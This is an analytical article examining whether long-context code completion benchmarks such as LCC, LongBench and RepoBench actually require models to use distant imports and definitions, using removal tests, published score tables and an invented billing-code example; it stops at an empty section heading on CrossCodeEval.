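# Do Long-Context Code Completion Benchmarks Test the Use of Distant Dependencies?

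## The task and what counts as using a distant dependency

Code completion means predicting code that a programmer has not yet typed. A long-context code completion benchmark measures how well a language model does this when the input is long. Its makers take source files, hide one line or statement (the target line), give the model thousands of tokens of the surrounding code and compare its output with the hidden original. If the target lines are easy to predict from the few lines above them, a model can score high without using an import or a definition far back in the prompt, though readers often take a high score as evidence that it can find and use one.

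### Tokens, windows and gaps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. English prose has about 1.33 tokens per word, according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process in one call. The same paper lists windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol.

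Most source files are much smaller than a 200,000-token context window. *LongCoder* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average Python file on GitHub is 2,090 tokens long, so the window would hold about 95 of them. The ordinary models in the paper's comparison took only 512 tokens of code, too few for a file of average length.

In next-line completion, the model continues from a prompt that stops where the target line begins. In fill-in-the-middle completion, the prompt also contains the code after the gap. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) introduced a simple training method that cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, moves the middle to the back, and trains the model on the rearranged text as usual. Programmers mostly edit existing files, so fill-in-the-middle completion is closer to their daily work. The code after the gap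 also gives the model more places to copy from.

The surrounding code can be in-file context, from the file the model is completing, or cross-file context, from other files in the same repository. *CARET* (2026) notes that a correct line often depends on names and signatures from those other files.

The two standard scores are exact match (EM) and edit similarity (ES). EM is the percentage of predictions identical to the reference line. ES ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when fewer character edits are needed to turn the prediction into the reference. Neither is ideal, because a correct line that is worded differently fails EM, and a line that calls the wrong function still gets credit under ES.

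### Four routes to a correct line

Here is an invented file from a billing program:

```python
from ledger.rounding import to_cents            # line 4

# ... about 600 lines of other code ...

def close_invoice(invoice, subtotal, tax):
    """Add the tax, round, and store the total."""
    invoice.total = to_cents(subtotal + tax)    # target line
```

A distant dependency is an import, definition or signature that determines what the target line should be but lies outside the nearby context, which is the code immediately before that line. The import on line 4 is a distant dependency. At ten tokens a line, it is about 6,000 tokens before the target line. Nothing inside `close_invoice` shows that this project rounds with `to_cents`, so a programmer who had not seen the import might well write `round(subtotal + tax, 2)`.

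A model can complete the line correctly by reading the import, because the word "round" in the comment and a function imported from a module called `rounding` are enough to determine the name.

The model can also copy a recent call. If the function just above, `close_credit_note`, ends with `note.total = to_cents(subtotal + tax)`, the model only has to replace `note` with `invoice`. This is fine as programming help, and *SynthCoder* (2025), which catalogues the faults of completion models, accepts repetition of nearby code wherever it gives the correct result, but the model would have written the same line if the import were missing.

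The pattern may instead sit 400 lines back, in a function that closes quotes, or in another file. A model can adapt such similar code even if that code defines nothing the target line uses. Because the model is still using distant code, it is easy to mistake for one that looked up the import. Benchmark makers sometimes supply similar code by accident. *SpecAgent* (2025) points out that many benchmarks remove a function but leave its callers and tests in the repository, where a retrieval tool can find them, even though those callers would not exist yet in real development.

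Finally, the model may guess from what it learned in training. To guess a private helper like `to_cents`, it would need to have been trained on this project. Popular libraries are much easier to guess. A model hardly needs to see `import numpy as np` to write `np.`, because nearly everyone uses that abbreviation. If a project is public, the model may also have been trained on it. Guo and colleagues concede that the training data of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, must have included most if not all of their test files.

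They also print a real case similar to the invented one. A file imports a function named `timestamp_now` at the top, and the target line stores the current time in a variable. Codex completed the line correctly with a window of 2,048 tokens but not with one of 512. Every model in the comparison predicted that the line should store the current time, and those with short windows lacked only the function's name. It is a good example but not a clean experiment, because the shorter window cut off all the other distant code along with the import.

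### Length, distance and need

The length of a prompt, the distance to a dependency, and whether the model needs that dependency are three different properties. If the target in the invented file were instead the next line, `return invoice.total`, the prompt would still be over 6,000 tokens long. But everything the line uses would be just above it, so the item would have a long prompt and no distant dependency.

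If we put `close_credit_note` directly above the original target line, the model can copy the line from that function and does not need the import. The prompt is still long and the dependency is still far away. The import is also still a real dependency in the programmer's sense, since the program crashes if someone deletes it.

For text in general, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* that grouping tasks by input length puts different kinds of tasks together. They proposed asking how much information a task requires (its scope) and how hard that information is to find (its dispersion). They consider information easier to find when it is repeated in more places in the document, as it is by the credit-note function.

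In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) quantified both ideas and tested four current models on 6,550 questions about long documents. As inputs grew, scores fell sharply on questions whose evidence was widely scattered and stayed fairly steady on questions whose evidence was close together. The questions are not about code, and dispersion differs from distance, because a single block of evidence has a dispersion of zero wherever it lies. If the import is the only evidence counted, an import 6,000 tokens back has the same dispersion as one on the line above.

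Predictions in prose seldom need distant text. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much preceding text a model needed to predict the next token correctly and with confidence in passages of up to 7,000 tokens. The last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75 to 80 percent of the passages. The study included only tokens that the model could predict in the first place, and the figure does not carry over directly to lines of code. In the invented target line, nearby code is enough to predict `invoice`, `subtotal`, `tax` and the punctuation, but `to_cents` depends on the import, and the line as a whole fails without that token.

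### A working definition

An item, meaning a prompt together with its target line, tests a distant dependency for a model if the model succeeds with the dependency present and fails when an experimenter removes or changes only that dependency. For an item *i*, a model *M* and a dependency *d*:

$$\Delta(i, M) = P_M(\text{correct} \mid \text{full prompt}) - P_M(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt with } d \text{ removed or changed})$$

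Both terms are probabilities of producing the original target line, including when the experimenter changes *d* so that a different line would now be right. A difference near 1 means that the item tests the dependency. A difference near 0 can arise in two opposite ways, as these made-up figures for the invoice item show:

| Model | With the import | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the import | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
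| Saw this project in training | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Cannot use text that far back | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The item is identical in all three rows, so whether it tests a distant dependency depends on the model as well as the item. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) similarly defines the difficulty of a single example relative to a model, by comparing the log-probability of the right answer with and without the input. It notes that encrypting a text preserves all its information but makes the text useless to a model that cannot decrypt it.

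Researchers often use one model to choose the test material for others. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) scores models only on tokens that benefit from long context, selected by how much better a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts them from the full text than from a local chunk. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a token that Llama-3.1-8B could not guess from the local chunk may be easy for a model with more learned knowledge.

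*When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to applying the definition to code. The researchers took 17 cases from five Python projects in which a helper function's signature had changed, and asked models to write a call to the helper. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024, passed all 17 with the current signature in the prompt, 1 with no signature and none with an outdated one. For gpt-4.1-mini the counts were 15, 1 and 1. Removing the current signature therefore lowered the pass rate by 16/17 (0.94) for Qwen and 14/17 (0.82) for gpt-4.1-mini. Qwen's perfect score is partly due to selection, because the researchers had dropped two cases that it failed with the current signature. Each task also asks for a single call and comes with little other code, so the results show that the models needed the signature but don't test whether they can use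 one that is far away.

The only case that both models passed without a signature is `Session.get` from the popular `requests` library, which they presumably knew from training. A removal test would therefore class it as not testing the dependency. But when the prompt contained the outdated signature, Qwen followed it and got the call wrong. So removal can miss a dependency that a model uses when it is present, which is a reason to also run definition edits (changes to a distant definition that alter the correct line).

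The word "only" in the definition also matters. Vakilian and colleagues compute nearly the same difference, a token's probability given the full text minus its probability given the last 32 tokens, but this removes all the distant text at once. A large value therefore shows that something far back helped, but not whether it was the import or similar code.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, add context instead of removing it. They start with the in-file context, add one piece retrieved from another file, and record the change in the likelihood of the target line. Only 15 percent of the pieces helped. The results of adding and removing context can differ. For example, the import and an old call to `to_cents` may each help when added alone, but if the prompt contains both, deleting either one changes nothing because the other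 remains.

Average accuracy can also understate how many completions extra context affects. *Deep Learning-based Code Completion* (2025) compared a baseline model with one that also received information about method calls. Of the completions that at least one model got right, 78 percent were right with both, 14 percent only with the extra context and 8 percent only without it. The net gain is about 5 points, but the outcome differed on 22 percent of these completions.

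### Why the scores matter

For three open models, Belcak and colleagues found that each generated token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Much research therefore tries to make long context cheaper or extend it further by changing how models encode position, which tokens they attend to, or how much of the prompt they keep. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks for judging such methods, several of which include code.

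LongBench is a collection of tasks that includes code completion. *S⁴R* (Han, Wu and Tu, 2026) used it to support the claim that a model's stored record of the prompt can shrink up to fivefold with little loss of accuracy. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) used 500 items from the Long Code Completion benchmark to test compressing code into images. It kept only prompts of more than 5,000 tokens "to emphasize long-context difficulty", but a long prompt does not ensure that completing the code requires information from far back in it.

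If few items need distant code, a benchmark of this kind can miss serious damage to a model's ability to use it. Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, used artificial retrieval tasks and found that models with sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to a fixed stretch of text before it, had trouble with references more than one window back. If 5 items in 100 test a distant dependency for such a model, losing every one of those dependencies would lower its exact-match score by about 5 points. Losing half would lower it by 2 or 3 points, which is about the standard error of a score near 50 percent on 500 items.

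*LongCodeZip* (2025) presents a method for shortening code prompts. It reports that most competing methods did about as well on long code completion as choosing code at random, and that their edit similarity barely rose when they kept more code. This would happen if the methods selected code poorly, or if the target lines seldom depended on the code being cut.

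## Long single files with randomly chosen lines

Guo and colleagues built the Long Code Completion benchmark (LCC) in 2023 because existing tests used too little code. In CodeXGLUE, an earlier collection of code tasks, completion prompts averaged 478 tokens for Python and 365 for Java. LCC's prompts are four to five times as long, and each contains code from a single file.

### How LCC is built

The researchers started with openly licensed GitHub files in Python, Java and C#. They removed near-copies to get rid of forked projects, and they removed files that a standard parser could not read. They also discarded files shorter than 512 tokens or longer than 10,000. For each language they sampled 100,000 examples for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing.

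The task is next-line completion. The target in each development or test file is one line chosen at random from those that are not comments, have at least three tokens, and come after more than 512 tokens of code.

The Python prompts have a mean length of 1,993 tokens and a median of 1,438. The medians for Java and C# are 1,307 and 1,396. These are code tokens, where a name such as `to_cents` counts as one token. Language models split code into smaller tokens. *Code Llama* (2023), which introduced a family of code models from Meta, counted the Python prompts both ways and reported medians of 1,438 code tokens and 3,300 model tokens.

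The 512-token rule ensures that the prompt contains distant code, but no step in the procedure checks whether the target line uses any of it. A line such as `i += 1` has three tokens and qualifies. In the invented billing file, `return invoice.total` is as likely to become the target as the line that calls `to_cents`. Removing near-copies does not help either, because that step compares whole files with one another and leaves repetition within a file.

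Choosing lines at random is useful to makers of completion tools because the score then estimates how often a model would correctly complete an ordinary line in a fairly long file.

### What its makers found

Guo and colleagues expected few lines to depend on distant code, writing that code completion "largely relies on local context". They checked this by looking at attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes when a model processes the current one. In CodeGPT, a small code model, a window of 256 tokens held more than 90 percent of the total attention weight, averaged over 100 Python examples and all layers.

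That fits their view, but it is weak evidence about what a model needs. The average covers every token, and much of any program is punctuation, keywords and names that also appear a line or two above. In the invented target line, the model might find `to_cents` using a small share of its attention. The remaining 10 percent could be unimportant or could supply most of the imported names.

The ablation is more informative. LongCoder, the model that the paper introduced with the benchmark, lets each token attend to the 512 tokens before it and to two kinds of special token that it can reach from anywhere later in the file. Memory tokens sit at the ends of lines that contain an import or that define a class or function. Bridge tokens sit at regular intervals, and each one summarises the stretch of code before it. The researchers removed each kind in turn, and then cut the prompt to its last 512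 tokens:

| Version of LongCoder | EM: Python | EM: Java | EM: C# | ES: Python | ES: Java | ES: C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.61 | 25.96 | 31.22 | 54.82 | 60.81 | 64.18 |
| No memory tokens | 16.80 | 24.87 | 30.16 | 53.90 | 60.35 | 63.61 |
| No bridge tokens | 17.54 | 25.88 | 30.80 | 51.92 | 57.48 | 59.09 |
| Last 512 tokens only | 16.66 | 24.17 | 28.81 | 50.63 | 55.97 | 57.79 |

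Cutting the prompt lowered EM by 0.95 points in Python, 1.79 in Java and 2.41 in C#. On 10,000 Python items, that is a net loss of 95 correct lines out of 1,761. ES fell further, by 4.19, 4.84 and 6.39 points.

Guo and colleagues took this as evidence that long context matters. The loss appeared in all three languages and brought LongCoder down to about the level of UniXcoder, an earlier model limited to 512 tokens of input. This similarity makes it less likely that LongCoder did worse merely because short prompts differed from its training data.

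LongCoder kept 92 to 95 percent of its exact matches with only the last 512 tokens, or about 50 lines. A better model made much more difference than a longer prompt. With 512 tokens of context, CodeGPT scored 12.24 on Python and UniXcoder scored 16.55, a gap more than four times as large as LongCoder's drop from shortening the context.

The other rows help show which distant code mattered. Without memory tokens, EM fell by 0.8 to 1.1 points, while ES fell by less than a point. When the researchers kept memory tokens but spaced them evenly instead of placing them at imports and definitions, EM stayed almost as low in Java and C# and recovered a little under half of its loss in Python. So access to the definitions in particular seems to have helped, with a net gain of about one line in a hundred. But a memory token can also carry information about the code around it, so this comparison doesn't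 isolate the effect of the definition itself.

Removing bridge tokens had almost the opposite effect. EM hardly changed in Python and Java, but ES fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points across the three languages, most of the drop LongCoder showed when the prompt was cut. The researchers suggest that bridge tokens help the model understand the code and produce more accurate patterns. The model may simply have picked up the file's recurring patterns from similar code, which would make its output look more like the reference without making the function name correct.

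LongCoder may also have been too weak to use the code it could access. It has 150 million parameters, reads at most 4,096 tokens, and stores information for at most 592 of them at a time. A larger model with full access to the file might gain more from it, so the small loss could reflect the model's limits as well as the benchmark's contents.

The paper's two case studies show that at least some lines in LCC depend on distant code. One is the `timestamp_now` example described earlier, which LongCoder also completed correctly. The other is a Java function that converts a record to XML by calling the methods of a class called `GaitReEducation` one after another. The function has just called `getGaitAspect`, and the target line calls `getDetails`. LongCoder completed this line correctly, as did Codex with a 2,048-token window, but with a 512-token window Codex could only guess at a method. The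 distant code contained the method's name and showed which method came next, so the model may have followed a sequence as well as looked up a definition. The researchers chose both examples to show their model's strengths, so the examples don't show how common such lines are.

### A retest with larger models

The Code Llama team repeated a version of the comparison with models of up to 34 billion parameters, more than 200 times the size of LongCoder. Most LCC files are short, so the team drew a new sample of 1,472 items spread more evenly across file sizes, with a mean length of about 17,000 model tokens. By the team's count, a quarter of the Python prompts had more than 10,371 code tokens, so either LCC's upper limit was not strict or the two groups counted tokens differently.

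*Code Llama* tested each model before and after extra training on long inputs. After the training, the model read the whole file. Before it, the model read only the last 4,000 tokens, because it could not produce meaningful completions from longer prompts. Across three model sizes and three languages, EM was 1.4 to 4.1 points higher with the whole file. The paper concludes that long contexts are informative for code completion.

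The comparison changes both the model and the prompt, but the extra training probably does not explain the gain. On prompts shorter than 4,000 tokens, which both versions process in full, the training lowered BLEU (another measure of similarity to the reference) by up to 2 points.

More context helped, but the versions given only 4,000 tokens still reached 92 to 97 percent of the whole-file EM. Four thousand tokens is roughly 400 lines, which is enough to include plenty of similar code and many real dependencies. The gain was no larger for bigger models, at 2.4 to 4.1 points with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 to 2.7 with 34 billion. That counts against the idea that LongCoder lost so little mainly because it was small. But bigger models also have more learned knowledge, and the training data here included LCC items, which may have reduced the models' need for the distant code.

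### LongBench and its truncation test

Many later papers use the version of LCC in *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a set of 21 long-text tasks in English and Chinese. *LongBench* samples 500 LCC items and scores them by edit similarity. The items average 1,235 words, which makes LCC the shortest of the 21 tasks, compared with an average of 6,711 words across all the English items.

Bai and colleagues judged code completion a suitable long-context task because a model has to attend across long sequences, following relationships such as those between class and function definitions. Liu and colleagues repeat this reasoning in their 2025 survey. Code can require this kind of attention, but the lines sampled from LCC were chosen at random, so they do not necessarily require it. The reasoning fits LongBench's second code task, RepoBench-P, better because its makers chose lines that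 use code from other files.

To show that LongBench needs long context, Bai and colleagues ran three models with inputs cut to 4,000 tokens, cut to 8,000, or left at full length. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and ChatGLM2-6B-32k did better with more input, and the researchers concluded that truncated inputs did not contain enough information for the benchmark's tasks.

That may be true of the benchmark as a whole, but the test shows very little about LCC. The published scores average all the tasks, and LCC accounts for at most a twelfth of the average. Better question-answering scores could raise the average even if the LCC score stayed the same.

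Most LCC prompts are also too short for the test to affect them. Code Llama reports a median prompt length of about 3,000 to 3,300 tokens in each language, so a limit of 4,000 leaves more than half of them whole. LongBench cuts longer prompts in the middle. At a limit of 4,000, it keeps about 2,000 tokens from each end, which always includes the code just before the target line and usually includes the imports at the top of the file. The invented billing prompt, at about 6,000 tokens, would lose its middle third and keep both the import and the function that needs it.

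In a second test, Bai and colleagues measured how well three models could answer from memory by giving them the questions without the documents. On HotpotQA, which is based on Wikipedia, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 31.7 without the documents and 51.6 with them. This control is useful, but they ran it only on the eight question-answering tasks. It does not transfer directly to LCC, which has no separate question, so removing all the context would leave nothing to complete. An equivalent test would keep the nearby context and remove the rest, as other researchers have since done with the longest LCC items. The control would have been easy to run on RepoBench-P, because LongBench already stores the code from other files separately from the file being completed.

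The ordinary LCC scores suggest that the control was worth running. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 54.7, and Llama2-7B-chat, with a window of only 4,000 tokens, scored 52.4. On a task that required matching a summary to one of 30 English passages, they scored 71.0 and 9.8, respectively. Bai and colleagues noted that the code scores do not separate strong and weak models well.

### Scores by length

Bai and colleagues also made a version called LongBench-E, with 100 items from each code task in each of three length ranges. These are the edit-similarity scores, with lengths in words:

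| Model (2023) | LCC: under 4,000 | LCC: 4,000–8,000 | LCC: over 8,000 | RepoBench-P: under 4,000 | RepoBench-P: 4,000–8,000 | RepoBench-P: over 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 58.8 | 52.2 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 57.5 | 49.2 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 40.4 |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 50.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| XGen-7B-8k | 37.1 | 36.3 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 35.1 | 38.8 |
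| InternLM-7B-8k | 47.4 | 36.0 | 39.1 | 32.3 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 51.3 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 40.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 55.1 | 58.7 | 55.4 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 49.3 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 56.1 | 59.5 | 46.5 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 41.4 |

On LCC, LongChat scored 10 points higher on the longest files than on the shortest, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 11 points lower. Bai and colleagues treat a steep decline across lengths as a sign that a model handles long text badly. However, these scores do not establish that LongChat uses distant code well or that GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k fails to.

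The accuracy of a model that reads only the last 50 lines could stay flat or rise with file length if the target lines in longer files are no harder to predict from nearby code. Long files may even be easier if they contain many similar functions, because the model has more to copy.

The decline is just as ambiguous. GPT-3.5 may have missed definitions far back in the file, or the extra code may have interfered with its use of nearby context that was enough on its own. Each range contains different files and target lines, so the lines in the longer files may also have been harder for it at any prompt length. Chance matters too, with only 100 items in a range. If single-item scores have a standard deviation of about 35 points, the standard error of a difference between two ranges is about 5 points, so shifts of 10 or 11 points are only about two standard errors.

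Comparing two models on the same items avoids the problem of different files. LongChat and Llama2-7B-chat are a useful pair because both come from Llama2-7B. Llama2-7B-chat was 7 points ahead of LongChat on the shortest LCC files and 25 behind on the longest, where it was given only about 2,000 tokens from each end. This is the best sign in the table that having more of the file helps on the longest items.

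Even so, the two models were trained differently, and middle truncation also joins two unrelated pieces of code at the cut. The effect is much weaker in the ChatGLM2 pair, where the long-window version's lead grows from 4 points to 6. If seeing the whole file did help LongChat, it could have helped by providing similar code rather than definitions.

Results from newer models have not resolved the ambiguity. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* reports 2026 LCC scores by prompt length, with earlier code compressed to about half its size and the current function left as ordinary text. Glyph, which reads the earlier code as images, had nearly constant ES: 45.56 on the shortest prompts, 46.91 on the middle range and 44.09 on those over 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads the same kind of images, fell from 13.45 percent EM on the shortest prompts to 2.08 percent on the longest.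 The paper attributes the fall to small, crowded characters in the images. The longest range had only 48 items, of which Glyph completed 7 correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B completed 1.

### What recent papers infer from LCC

Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about what a higher score on these tasks shows. *ChampionKV* (2026), which compresses a model's stored record of the prompt, describes the code tasks as a test of understanding in "cross-file or extremely long codebase environments". That description partly fits RepoBench-P, but an average LCC item is one file of 1,235 words. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) presents a training method that raised scores on the same tasks, and says this is likely because the models became better at focusing on local context. It also mentions that the training data included code-completion examples, which may have taught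 the models the expected form of answer.

*Native Sparse Attention* (2025), from DeepSeek, uses LCC to support a new form of attention that reads only part of the prompt at each step. The new model scored 0.232, and a comparable model with full attention scored 0.163. The paper presents this as an advantage in code understanding and as part of the evidence that the design can handle varied long-context tasks. But the design includes a separate branch for the most recent 512 tokens, so better use of nearby code could also explain the gain. Both scores are also strangely low. If they are edit similarities on a scale from 0 to 1, they equal 23 and 16 points, while the weakest model in LongBench's 2023 comparison scored 38.6. Scores that low may depend heavily on whether a model answers with a line of code at all.

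An average over LongBench, where LCC is one task among many, can also understate how much models differ in their use of long inputs. *InfLLM-V2* (2025) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the first only on texts of about 4,000 tokens, then extended its window with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position information. They trained the second further on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks that test the use of long inputs, the first model averaged 40.63 and the second 84.26. On one of RULER's harder retrieval tasks, they scored 0 and 92. Their LongBench averages were much closer, at 37.86 and 42.30.

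Other papers limit how many earlier tokens a model may attend to and measure how much the score falls. In *SSA* (2025), reducing this number to 256 lowered a full-attention model's LCC score from 32.75 to 29.97, while the scores of two models with sparse attention rose slightly. In *DisSparse* (2026), which still uses the 2023 model LongChat, a limit of 256 tokens lowered the score by 8 percent on LCC, 16 percent on RepoBench-P and 34 percent on HotpotQA. So LCC needs less of the prompt than HotpotQA does, at least for this model. But these methods choose which tokens to keep from anywhere in the prompt, and can include an import at the top of the file, so a small drop does not prove that the distant code was unnecessary.

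*An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code* (Ghosh, 2026) used LCC to test whether models can handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. The average prompt was about 3,100 tokens. Two of the four models, Llama 2 and Sheared-LLaMA, had a training length of 4,096 tokens, so most of their prompts did not exceed it. EM was below 1 percent in every condition, and the conclusions about preserving code structure over long sequences are based on ES scores of about 25 or less. The study also compares FlashAttention with PagedAttention, which change how hardware computes or stores attention but not which tokens the model can use. A difference between their scores therefore cannot show that one helps a model use distant code better.

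Shortened versions of the benchmark make the problem worse. *MiniLongBench* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) cuts LongBench by 95 percent and ranks models in nearly the same order. It keeps 26 of the 500 LCC items. On the combined code tasks, 30B-Epsilon, with a 2,000-token window, scored 0.73, and Qwen2.5-14B, with a 128,000-token window, scored 0.66. On questions about a single document, they scored 0.20 and 0.35. Huang and colleagues selected items to reproduce the original results with less computation and did not look for distant dependencies. If 5 percent of LCC items tested a distant dependency, a selection of 26 would typically contain about one of them.

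## Lines chosen because they depend on other files

Two benchmarks from 2023 select lines that use code from elsewhere in the repository instead of sampling lines at random. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) finds these lines by following import statements, and *CROSSCODEEVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) finds them by provoking errors in a code checker. Both also report how models perform with and without cross-file code, so their results include the in-file-only baseline that LCC lacks.

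### How RepoBench picks a line

Liu and colleagues collected Python and Java repositories created on GitHub between February and August 2023, recent enough that few models of the time could have trained on them. They parsed each file to find imports from other files in the same repository, the lines that use an imported module, and the code that defines it. That defining code is the gold snippet for the target line.

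The target lines fall into three settings. In the first-use setting, the target line is the first in its file to use the imported module, so there is no earlier call to copy. In the later-use setting, the target line is a randomly chosen later use of the module. The third setting contains lines that use no cross-file module, to check that the added code does not make completions worse. The `to_cents` line in the invented billing file is a first use if nothing above it calls the function, and a later use if `close_credit_note` comes first.

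The prompt begins with snippets from the imported files, turned into comments and labelled with their paths. The path of the current file follows, then its import statements and up to 30 lines of code before the target line. For the billing file, the prompt would look roughly like this:

```python
# ledger/rounding.py
# def to_cents(amount):
#     """Round an amount of money to whole cents."""
#     return int(round(amount * 100))

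# billing/invoices.py
from ledger.rounding import to_cents

# ... up to 30 lines of code, ending with:
def close_invoice(invoice, subtotal, tax):
    """Add the tax, round, and store the total."""
```

The commented function at the top is the gold snippet. In the original file, about 600 lines separate the import from the target line. This layout drops most of them, leaving about 30.

RepoBench-C, the plain completion task, uses prompts of this kind. In RepoBench-P, which LongBench later reused, the candidate snippets are together too long to fit in the prompt. The average item has 44,028 tokens of material in Python and 139,406 in Java, so a retrieval method has to choose what to include.

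### What the import lines contribute

Before settling on this layout, Liu and colleagues tried several others with Codex, using 5,000 examples for each setting and language. These are the EM scores:

| Code in the prompt | Python: first use | Python: later use | Python: no cross-file use | Java: first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 lines | 7.30 | 36.28 | 36.34 | 7.00 |
| Last 120 lines | 7.96 | 43.44 | 38.56 | 7.32 |
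| Imports and last 30 lines | 22.28 | 38.90 | 38.46 | 22.72 |
| Cross-file snippets and last 30 lines | 19.64 | 41.62 | 39.12 | 23.58 |
| Snippets, imports and last 30 lines | 28.38 | 43.30 | 41.24 | 31.80 |

Given only the last 30 lines, Codex completed 7 percent of first uses and 36 percent of later uses in Python. Extending the prompt to 120 lines barely helped with first uses, but it helped with later uses as much as adding the imports and the snippets together, probably because the longer prompt contained more earlier calls.

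Adding only the import lines tripled EM on first uses, from 7.30 to 22.28. An import often contains the name that the target line needs, as it does for `to_cents`. Because the two prompts differ only in their import lines, this comparison is close to the removal test in the working definition, except that it removes all the imports and not just the relevant one. It is good evidence that many first-use lines depend on an import. But the imports were right above the last 30 lines, so the result does not show whether Codex could have used them from further away.

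An in-file-only baseline includes the file's imports, so a model without any cross-file code can still see the imported name. If adding cross-file code then helps little, the import may have been enough, even though the line was not predictable from nearby context.

### What the gold snippet adds

For the main retrieval experiment, Liu and colleagues ran Codex on RepoBench-P with different snippets in the prompt. The first-use setting has 10,867 items in Python and 10,599 in Java:

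| Cross-file code in the prompt | Python EM | Java EM |
|---|---|---|
| None (in-file-only baseline) | 26.75 | 30.73 |
| Random snippets | 28.06 | 31.34 |
| Gold snippet alone | 30.59 | 32.48 |
| Gold snippet first, then random snippets | 31.07 | 32.48 |
| Random snippets, then gold snippet last | 31.35 | 32.37 |
| Snippets chosen by UniXcoder, most relevant last | 32.12 | 32.69 |

Liu and colleagues chose the lines they call their most challenging because each one uses code from another file. On these lines, supplying the gold snippet alone raised exact match (EM) by 3.84 points in Python and 1.75 in Java. The run with only in-file context already reached 87 percent of the gold-snippet score in Python and 95 percent in Java.

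The comparison is confounded by how much of the current file each run could use. The in-file-only run could use up to 6,400 tokens of it, while the other runs reserved 1,600 tokens for it and kept at most 60 lines before the target. Adding the gold snippet therefore also removed some in-file context, which could hide part of the snippet's value.

The extra in-file code made almost no difference on lines with no cross-file use. These lines have no gold snippet, so the "gold snippet alone" run gave Codex only the shorter in-file context. In Python, it scored 41.10 with the shorter context and 40.79 with the longer one. In Java, the scores were 55.91 and 56.18. The extra code may matter slightly more for first uses. In the earlier experiment, going from 30 to 120 lines with the imports present added 1.3 points in Python and 0.6 in Java.

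A fairer comparison is between random snippets alone and random snippets with the gold snippet among them, because both runs had the same limits. Including the gold snippet raised scores by 3.0 to 3.3 points in Python and 1.0 to 1.1 in Java. These figures may slightly understate its benefit, since a random selection sometimes includes the gold snippet by chance. Liu and colleagues could run the random selection only once because their access to Codex was limited, and they describe its results as indicative.

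In the UniXcoder row, Codex received the snippets that UniXcoder rated most similar to the last three lines before the target. Codex did at least as well with these as with a guaranteed gold snippet. Yet in a separate retrieval test with at least ten candidates, UniXcoder ranked the gold snippet first for only 18 percent of Python first uses, and in the top five for 54 percent. For some lines, other code from the repository can evidently take the place of the definition.

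For StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, adding the gold snippet barely changed first-use EM in Python (32.19 without cross-file code, 32.27 with the snippet) and lowered it in Java from 18.75 to 16.95. Liu and colleagues suspect that StarCoder adapted poorly to prompts assembled from several files, and they consider it unreliable for comparing retrieval methods. Codex's results on the same target lines had shown a modest dependence on other files.

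### The items behind the totals

In Python, the 3.84-point gain is a net increase of about 417 lines, from 2,907 to 3,324. The totals would be the same if Codex had gained 1,000 lines and lost 583.

Only a comparison item by item can show how many lines changed. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, made one on 3,000 RepoBench items per language, divided equally among the three settings. They counted the lines that each model completed exactly:

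| Model and language | In-file only | Lost when cross-file code was added | Gained | With cross-file code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Python | 771 | 126 | 237 | 882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Java | 844 | 99 | 307 | 1,052 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Python | 373 | 166 | 214 | 421 |

Adding cross-file code changed DeepSeek-Coder-33B's outcome on 380 lines, though the net gain was only 48. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a net gain of 111 lines in Python, but it completed 237 lines only with the cross-file code. It completed another 645 both with and without that code, and these made up 73 percent of its successes with it.

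Those 237 lines, about 8 percent of the items, are the best candidates for a real cross-file dependency, but some of them are probably accidents. Any change to a prompt can make a borderline prediction right or wrong, and the 126 losses give an idea of how often that happens. Adding irrelevant code of the same length and counting the predictions that change would show how many gains to discount.

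### How CrossCodeEval is built

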